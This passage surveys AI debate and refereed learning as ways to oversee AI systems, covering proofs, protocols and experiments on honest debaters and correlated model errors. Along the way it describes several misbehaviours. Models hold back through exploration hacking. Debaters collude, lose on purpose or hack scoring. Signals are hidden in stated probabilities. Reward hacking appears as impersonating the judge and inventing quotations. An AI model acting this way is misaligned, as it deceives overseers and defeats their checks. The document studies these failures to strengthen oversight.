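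Suppose one model is better by more than the allowed slack, and the prover promoting it cares only about whether the verifier chooses it. By the definition of refereed learning, this prover can win with probability at least 1 − β by following the protocol, whatever the other prover does. It would deviate only if it expected another strategy to do at least as well. So in any equilibrium, where neither prover can gain by changing its strategy alone, the verifier chooses the better model with probability at least 1 − β.

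A strategic prover may still lie during the process. Once the verifier has caught one prover in a lie, it stops comparing answers, so the other could start lying unchecked. As a precaution, Canetti and colleagues suggest that the verifier end by asking the prover it caught which of the other's answers were false, and then check one of them. This takes one more look-up.

The equilibrium argument also leaves out the effort needed to follow the protocol. If the honest strategy takes exponential work, or thousands of laboratory experiments, the prover with the better model may not be able to carry it out. The argument also fails if a single seller pays both provers, because neither then has a reason to expose the other.

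## How the assumption compares with the premise of an honest AI debater

A prover that wants the verifier to choose its model may follow the protocol because honesty is the winning strategy. AI debate depends on the same reasoning. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, so that people could supervise answers too complex to check directly. The protocols above assume that one prover is honest, whereas AI debate aims to produce honesty through training.

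### The original proposal

Irving and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob. The simplest version of their game goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner, for example the debater that said the most useful true thing.

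The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself.

Suppose the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge has followed only one line of argument, just as the verifier in a board game follows only one line of play.

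The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hope training will lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Users could then take the trained system's answer without holding a debate. In the earlier protocols, by contrast, the verifier questions the provers about every problem.

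Irving and colleagues also prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play between debaters with unlimited computing power gives the right answer. Feige and colleagues had reached the same class with their two-prover game. The mathematics is essentially the same too, because "optimal play gives the right answer" means that the side with the right answer has a strategy that beats every opponent. The two approaches differ in why a player would use that strategy.

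### The two claims and the gap between them

The guarantee with one honest prover and the premise of AI debate are claims about different things:

- **One honest prover:** there is a fixed honest strategy such that, for every question and every strategy of the other prover, the verifier outputs the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε.
- **AI debate:** for every pair of debaters that training might produce, and for nearly all questions of the kind used in training, the debaters give the right answer.

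The first claim covers every question and every opponent, but it doesn't say that any prover will play the honest strategy. The second is about what trained systems actually do. To get from the first to the second, one has to add three conditions:

- the debaters play close to optimally;
- the honest strategy is within their ability;
- the judge applies the rules correctly.

Suppose the game treats both debaters alike, and training stops when neither could raise its chance of winning by more than δ. A debater that copied its opponent's strategy would win half the time, so neither debater can win more than 1/2 + δ of the time.

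Now suppose Alice gives a wrong answer to a share w of the questions. If Bob switched to the honest strategy, he would win at least 1 − ε of those debates. Assume he would also win half of the debates in which Alice is right. Switching can gain him at most δ, so

w(1 − ε) + (1 − w)/2 ≤ 1/2 + 2δ, and therefore w ≤ 2δ/(1/2 − ε).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Alice is wrong on at most 4.4% of questions. The calculation does not limit how often her arguments are misleading. If she has the right answer and a dishonest argument for it wins as often as an honest one, training does not favor the honest one.

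### When both debaters give the same wrong answer

The one-honest-prover assumption rules out a shared wrong answer, but in AI debate this has to be shown. The calculation above shows it only if Bob can switch to the honest strategy. If neither debater knows the right answer, neither can gain by changing sides, and their shared mistake remains even after perfect training. Two copies of one model are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

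Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge should reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify the admission. For example, a debater might say that a game won't be resolved within a hundred moves, and prove it by holding out that long. But they point out that if the judge accepts such admissions too readily, the best strategy is to claim that nobody can know anything, which makes debate useless.

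Training may also stop short of near-optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, after which one starts lying again and wins. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this, but the researchers know of no theory that guarantees stable training.

A capable model might even prevent its own improvement by never trying certain winning arguments so that training cannot reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The scores alone may make it look as if training has found the best strategy.

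### Flaws that neither debater can find

The second condition fails when a lie is much easier to tell than to refute. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* credits to Barnes (2020) and illustrates with prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to 89 into eleven ranges of eight and says that none of them contains a factor. She can stop at 89 because 90² is more than 8,051. Bob finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and challenges the range from 82 to 89. Alice has to divide that range further, and soon the judge can check 83 directly.

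Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Bob can use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce a factor. To win the debate, he must say which range contains a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find out. If Alice divides each range into ten, Bob has to choose correctly about 300 times in a row. Both debaters know that Alice's argument contains a false claim, but neither can locate it.

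Provers with unlimited computing power don't have this problem, because Bob could factor the number. The problem also doesn't arise in refereed delegation, even though honest servers have limited power, because the customer's program fixes the steps and an honest server has carried out every one of them. In a debate, the dishonest side can choose how to break the question down, and can pick parts that nobody can check.

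### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by again fixing the steps. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that people could check given enough time. The definition has the same form as the one-honest-prover guarantee. Whichever side is right, its honest strategy must win with probability above 1/2 against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. The honest strategy must run in polynomial time.

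Their simplest protocol for an argument of T steps resembles the debate about a circuit's gates. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Theorem 5.3 shows that this gives the right answer with certainty if human judgement is consistent. An honest debater needs on the order of T log T time, and the judge makes a constant number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The theorem allows cross-examination, in which the parties question fresh copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate. With language models, one can do this by deleting the earlier messages.

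In Theorem 6.2, human answers can vary at random, because people don't always agree. Suppose the debate is about whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step excludes a study for poor methods. Alice states the probability, say 3/4, that a human would find the study flawed. If Bob objects, people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 3/4. The honest side wins the whole debate with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

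This theorem needs a further condition because small errors can add up. If a conclusion requires 1,000 "yes" answers, and the probability of each drops from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of getting all 1,000 falls to 37%. The theorem therefore assumes a limit, set by a number K. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the conclusion may change by at most K times that amount.

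The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements, regardless of T. This is a strong theoretical result, but the constants are large. The protocol as printed needs about 20 million judgements to settle one objection when K = 1. A computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

The theorems also require that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately and that a full argument exists which people could check. Writing out that argument loses the main advantage of the original proposal, which is that the debaters expand only the part in dispute.

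Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters have some freedom in what they say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom in the protocol with varying human answers. The judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's stated probabilities, up to about 1/600 when K = 1. Alice can shift her numbers within this margin to convey information unrelated to the debate. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The one-honest-prover assumption excludes this only if the prescribed strategy leaves no choice. In a board game with several winning moves, for example, an honest prover could send a message through its choice of move.

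### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate still expands only one part of an argument, but it changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim for d levels. She earns points only if she is right about the direction of his error.

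Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides another flaw the same way at the next level, his error there is about one point. Hiding the flaw therefore helps Alice little, because she can't find it either.

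However, Bob can also use low estimates against a true argument. Alice needs her true argument to be stable to win, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe. For example, suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ = 10.

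The main result, Theorem 6.1, has two parts:

- **If Alice is honest:** suppose that, on nearly all questions, she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable. Then on nearly all questions her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
- **If Alice is dishonest:** for every strategy of hers, there is a Bob that limits her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a small error. Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that grows with 2^(3q) and 1/η², so q has to be small.

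The second part doesn't require stability. If Alice can't find a stable argument, the debate may reject a true claim, but it doesn't reward her for a false one.

By Theorem 6.2, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if training brings her strategy close enough to the best she can do against a Bob that responds well to it. The conditions are strict. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions if training comes within 0.01/4⁶, or about 2.4 millionths, of this optimum and her arguments are unstable on at most about 2.4 questions in a million.

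In doubly-efficient debate, one honest strategy for Bob works against every Alice. In prover-estimator debate, each Alice may require a different Bob, and the proof constructs that Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. The prover-estimator theorem therefore gives no single strategy that an honest Bob could be assumed to follow, and it relies on training to find a good Bob for the Alice at hand.

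According to a revision dated July 2026, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The theorem described here uses the corrected definition.

### A fixed honest strategy again

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), restores the original order. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If it is, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level, a human judges whether Alice's answer is right.

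Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, which needs a majority of 50. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one of them if he checks one of the 66 at random. If she had said that 50 of the 99 support it, a single error would overturn the claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol rejects such a narrow majority if the limit on ρ is 4.

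If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever strategy she uses. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this bound is 1/1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch her with 99% probability. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would require about 9.5 billion judgements.

| Protocol | Bob's strategy | Where it works | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | the same against every Alice | every question | people could check the whole written argument |
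| Prover-estimator debate | depends on Alice | on average over questions | a stable argument with few parts per level |
| Li and colleagues | the same against every Alice | every question | a stable argument |

In this protocol Bob follows a public rule and makes random choices, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or be a good debater. If the calculation is small enough, the judge could run it on an ordinary computer and would not have to trust a second AI to be honest.

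Li and colleagues also show that an honest Bob can't do much better if he and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Even if they see Alice's whole argument, they need on the order of ρᵈ questions to detect a false claim reliably. A faster protocol would have to exploit something about how people judge, and Li and colleagues doubt that the methods used for ordinary computer programs would work for people.

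### When the judge is wrong

In all these theorems, human judgement is the standard of truth. The verifier of a board game only has to apply the rules, but in a debate a person may have to decide whether a study is sound or a plan is wise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when those decisions are wrong on some questions.

Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggest using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to the better ones. These measures help most with random errors. If each judge is right 90% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. A majority vote does not correct a prejudice that all three judges share.

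A judge's average accuracy can also be misleading, because debaters influence which question the judge ends up answering. Suppose a debate can end with any of 1,000 questions and the judge is wrong on 20 of them. The judge is 98% accurate on a random question, but a debater that can steer the debate towards one of those 20 could win every time. Training would then reward it for finding the judge's mistakes.

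### What prevents collusion

The one-honest-prover assumption allows cheaters to coordinate freely, since the honest prover never joins them. With only two provers, at most one can cheat, so a cheater has no one to collude with.

In AI debate, the main defence against collusion is the zero-sum score. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither can gain by helping the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

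This defence works only if the debaters' sole goal is a high score. A system with another goal might lose on purpose, or leave a false answer unchallenged because people believing it would serve that goal. Irving and colleagues also mention a powerful debater that hacks the software so that both sides always win. They hope its opponent would report the attempt, but an opponent that stood to benefit from the hack would have no reason to.

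### Premises of a debate-based safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then sends back a paper. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

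The sketch never assumes that one debater is honest. It has to establish honesty, which it defines as giving correct answers, through four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small during use, because the developers keep training the system through debate.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

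The first claim requires an efficient honest strategy that training can find. It also requires evidence that the models aren't deliberately underperforming. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get this evidence, and they call this a major gap.

The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time, though they expected their argument to work with better protocols too. They had no evidence yet that the relevant research questions have stable arguments. Some sound judgements may rest on experience that nobody can break into a chain of subclaims. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice.

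Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic errors by the judges, because they expect random errors to cancel out during training. They think good human input will be one of the hardest parts to obtain. The judge in their sketch is a model that imitates people, and it could collude with the system it judges.

The fourth claim is that the remaining errors do limited damage. If 1% of the system's actions are bad, 1,000 actions should include about ten bad ones. The claim is plausible if sabotage takes a hundred bad actions, but not if it takes five. The developers reset the data centre after each run so that bad actions can't build up, but copies of one model might coordinate across runs without communicating.

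Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Li and colleagues' protocol would strengthen the second claim because it works on every question, not only on average. It would not help with models that hold back or judges with systematic biases.

### Is a model sampled many times a noisy oracle?

A language model can give different answers to the same question. One could therefore treat its samples as replies from a noisy oracle and use them to play the hyper-game, which needs only one correct reply at each step. The comparison that follows is analysis, not a published result.

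Suppose a debater has the winning side of a board game and has to make 50 moves. Each move keeps the win with probability 99%, and a perfect opponent exploits any mistake. The debater survives with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5%.

A debater that is right 99% of the time loses about two games in five from a winning position. The honest prover in the earlier protocols never makes a losing move, so this debater does not qualify as one.

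If the mistakes are random, the hyper-game nearly eliminates them. With three samples per step, all three are wrong with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance of this in any of 50 steps is at most 0.005%. A model that was right on only 30% of its samples would do almost as well with 30 samples per step, with about a 0.1% chance of failure in 50 steps. A majority vote would usually fail with such a model if its wrong replies tended to agree.

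Mistakes that recur in every sample differ from random ones. Suppose the model has a misconception about one position in a thousand and always chooses a losing move there. These positions account for a tenth of its mistakes, and the rest are random. The table gives the chance of surviving 50 moves if the positions come up at random.

| Kind of mistake | 1 sample | 3 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
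| All random | 60.5% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| One in ten recurs in every sample | 60.5% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| All recur in every sample | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% |

A skilled opponent would do more damage by steering the game towards positions the model misunderstands. If the opponent can always reach such a position, the model always loses, however many samples the verifier takes. In the noisy-oracle model, this corresponds to a line that blocks every correct reply to one decisive question, a case that Feige and colleagues rule out by assumption.

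The noisy oracle setting also assumes a truthful prover, whose replies are sometimes corrupted by noise, so repeating a question eventually brings a correct reply. With a language model, the errors come from the prover itself. A model that has learned to defend a false answer may defend it in every sample. Using several different models would help only where they don't make the same errors.

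## Evidence on whether one AI debater can be counted on to be honest

For AI debate to produce a right answer, at least one debater must have that answer and argue for it honestly, and the judge must be able to tell that it is right. Most debate experiments test only the judge. Researchers choose a question with a known answer, then tell one debater to defend that answer and the other to defend a wrong one. The right answer is therefore always in the debate, so the results can't show how often both debaters would have missed it.

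### Giving one debater the right answer

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used this design for questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text.

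With debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Judges that were language models chose it 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. Human judges were then right 78% of the time, and model judges 54%.

The models also argued better for right answers than for wrong ones, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. This supports what Irving and colleagues claimed, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a program exposes invented quotations. But when human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, often picking poor quotations. Having the right answer did not make that debater an honest prover in the earlier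 sense, because it had no strategy that reliably wins.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the design to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models. Debate again beat consultancy. But when weaker judges could see everything the debaters could, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

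Kenton and colleagues also read 24 text-only debates in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. Most of the errors came from the judge rather than from a lack of honest argument. The judge's faulty logic caused 12 of them, though the losing side had often pointed out the flaw correctly in those debates. The judge's inattention caused two more. In three debates, the debater with the right answer argued badly. Six questions were ambiguous, and one depended on information the judge couldn't check.

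### When a debater chooses its own side

Kenton and colleagues also studied open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model itself would give, and the other, the antagonist, must defend the alternative. They reused their existing debates for this, labelling as protagonist whichever debater had defended the model's own choice.

The protagonist had the right answer for 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. The antagonist was right whenever the protagonist was wrong, but only because each question had two options and the rules gave the antagonist the one the protagonist hadn't chosen. If both copies had chosen freely and picked the same answer, they would have agreed on a wrong answer for 12%, 16% and 29% of the questions. A judge that had to pick one of their answers could then have been right on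 at most 71% of the image questions.

Forcing a second debater to oppose the protagonist helped weak judges notice when the protagonist was wrong. They noticed much more often than when a model argued alone for an answer it had chosen, but they were also somewhat less likely to accept a right answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that letting both debaters choose their answers freely might improve accuracy further. That would also remove the guarantee that one of them argues for the right answer.

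A debater assigned the right answer may defend it poorly if the model believes the wrong one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions before the debates and found that the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If this also holds for factual questions, the honest side is at a disadvantage when the model is mistaken. Subjective questions have no correct answers, so the experiment could not test this directly.

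In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the debaters don't have to take opposing sides. A proposer solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with the solution. If the critic endorses a wrong solution, neither debater is right. This could happen often, because the models used as debaters solved only 61–74% of the problems when working alone.

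The experiment used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, but made no difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their critic also had no reward for opposing the proposer, so the results are better evidence of whether a second model knows the right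 answer than of whether competition makes it honest.

A debater with a wrong answer may not see that it is losing, and so may not concede. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked debaters to estimate their chances. In 61.7% of debates between different models, both put their own chance of winning above 75%, although only one could win. This never happened when a model debated itself and had been told the odds were even. A judge therefore can't find the honest debater by asking each one how sure it is.

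### What training does to the debaters

The experiments above used models that had not been trained to debate. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both note that developers had already trained the models to be honest, among other things, which may have handicapped the side defending a wrong answer. Training for debate rewards winning, so it could strengthen that side.

An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on the same kind of reading questions. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. But each debater still defended an assigned answer, so this supports only the claim that the judge can tell which debater is right.

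In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play two roles and let it find its own answers. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob argues that her answer is wrong. A weaker model votes eight times on whether she is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The training never uses the true answers.

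When Alice trained without Bob, it learned to win with wrong answers. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob as critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. This is the best evidence so far that competition can keep a debater honest about its answers, but it covers only mathematics problems with a definite solution.

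Bob did not become honest. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He earned points only when the judge voted against her. At her peak Alice was right in about three debates out of four, so Bob was arguing for a false conclusion in about as many.

Only one debater has to be honest, so Bob's dishonesty does no harm when Alice is right, as long as the judge sides with her. In the remaining quarter of the debates, Alice is wrong and the judge needs Bob. But if Bob attacks every answer, the judge can't infer from an attack that the answer is wrong, and has to check Bob's reasons. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob began to invent quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues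 think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

In a separate test, Bob was trained with the true answers and learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, Bob improved only slowly. A debater can therefore lose even when it has the right answer and is rewarded for defending it.

Kenton and colleagues also prompted Alice to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as before. This suggests that the reward can restore honesty, but they call the test mild. Training might not remove a model's own lasting aim as easily as it overrode an instruction in a prompt.

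### Whether people can tell

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on topics few of them knew, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. The researchers chose the statements and the judges so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

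Before the debate, 41.3% of the individual judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Consultancy brought no improvement. The percentages match 38 and 53 out of 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Debate probably helped, but these judges may still have done no better than chance. Group votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3% accuracy.

All of these errors occurred even though one debater always had the true statement. Khan and colleagues' human judges did much better, but they could rely on verified quotations. Debate's effect on the accuracy of model judges varied widely. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

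In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about detective mysteries with known culprits. They had the debaters use rhetorical tactics such as excessive length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first thing they hear. These tactics swayed the human judges. A debater with the right answer may therefore need the same tactics to win, in which case training would reward it for arguing dishonestly for right answers.

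### Whether honesty pays more as models improve

Khan and colleagues' result suggests that the advantage of the truth grows as debaters become more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. When people were unsure of an answer, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. In one experiment, arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general.

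The two results may be compatible, because the people in the second set of experiments heard only one side. Khan and colleagues saw the same thing in consultancy, where a lone adviser argues to a judge. Selecting the adviser's most persuasive arguments helped it more when it defended wrong answers than right ones, and the judge became less accurate. The advantage of arguing for the right answer grew only when an opponent could reply and a program checked the quotations.

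Even with an opponent, the trend doesn't always hold. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, every debater did better when arguing for the right answer, but on questions without a hidden article this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of debaters and judges, and found that this had almost no effect on one set of yes-or-no questions. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate did best of the four methods in that study, but all four worked less well as the system under supervision grew stronger. The study also assumes that the debaters oppose each other rather than work together to deceive the judge.

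*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces debate with a process in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with a consensus. With one pair of models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed account than to decide between two skilled opponents. But if both models make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to work through.

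### How often both debaters are wrong

Suppose each of two models is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the models always fail together, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

p² + r · p(1 − p),

where p is the share each gets wrong alone.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured such correlations among models that decide how bets on real events turned out, and found values from 0.529 to 0.689. The table applies these values to models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

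| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.529 | 5.8% |
| 0.689 | 7.2% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10% |

With these correlations, the one-honest-prover assumption fails about six or seven times as often as it would if the provers were independent. The two copies at the bottom of the table always give the same answer, so the second copy adds nothing unless the rules force it to disagree.

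These failures limit the accuracy of debate. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time when one debater was guaranteed to have the right answer. If both debaters were wrong on 7% of questions and the judges did equally well on the rest, they would be right on at most 0.93 × 0.88, or about 82%, of all questions.

How strongly the models' errors correlate depends on the task. In prediction markets, the models often retrieve ambiguous or misleading evidence, which misleads all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises every good forecaster, but this doesn't explain why the models' errors are so much more correlated than people's.

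Taking more samples removes only the random part of a model's error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities to within an order of magnitude. It split each error into a part that recurs whenever the model answers that question and a part that varies between samples. The varying parts were almost uncorrelated, so averaging cancels them. But the recurring errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give extreme values less weight. Errors in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

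### Different ways to measure shared errors

Models can all be wrong about a question without giving the same wrong answer. This matters because a verifier immediately accepts a wrong answer that they all give, but can at least see that they disagree when their answers differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The study found that models agree more in their errors when they are more accurate, come from the same developer, or share an underlying design. So even if more accurate models are wrong together less often, their shared errors may be harder to notice. The study also notes that some wrong answers attract better models because they are closer to the truth, so agreement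 need not come from shared training data.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a broader measure of how similar two models are. As *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes it, this measure also corrects for accuracy, but it counts agreement on right answers too and uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options. However, the one-honest-prover assumption depends on how often neither model has the right answer, which the similarity score alone doesn't show.

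*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that. It asks each model every question five times and compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts those where both models give the same wrong answer. It then corrects for how often other models share a wrong answer to that question. If two independent models were each wrong 10% of the time, both would be wrong in only 1/19 of these pairs, or about 5%, before the correction.

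### Adding more models

Adding debaters lowers the chance that none has the right answer, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, 15 models that were each wrong on half the questions would all be wrong on only one question in 32,768. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3% of each. This was far more than a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted. Limiting the pool to one model per provider did not close the gap.

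The counts are small, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail a question. But the counts suggest that all current models fail on a few of the same questions, so the correlation between two models is a poor guide to how often every model in a large group fails. The Verde paper raises a similar concern about trainers that fail together.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a verifier could gain if it needed only one of several models to be right. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the best of 15 models was right 90.5% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

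A protocol that needs only one honest prover could in principle reach that 98.4%, but random guessing could produce a figure that high. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 98.7% of the time. A model that guessed correctly couldn't defend its answer in a debate, so the share of questions on which some model can both give the right answer and justify it must be lower. These experiments did not measure that share.
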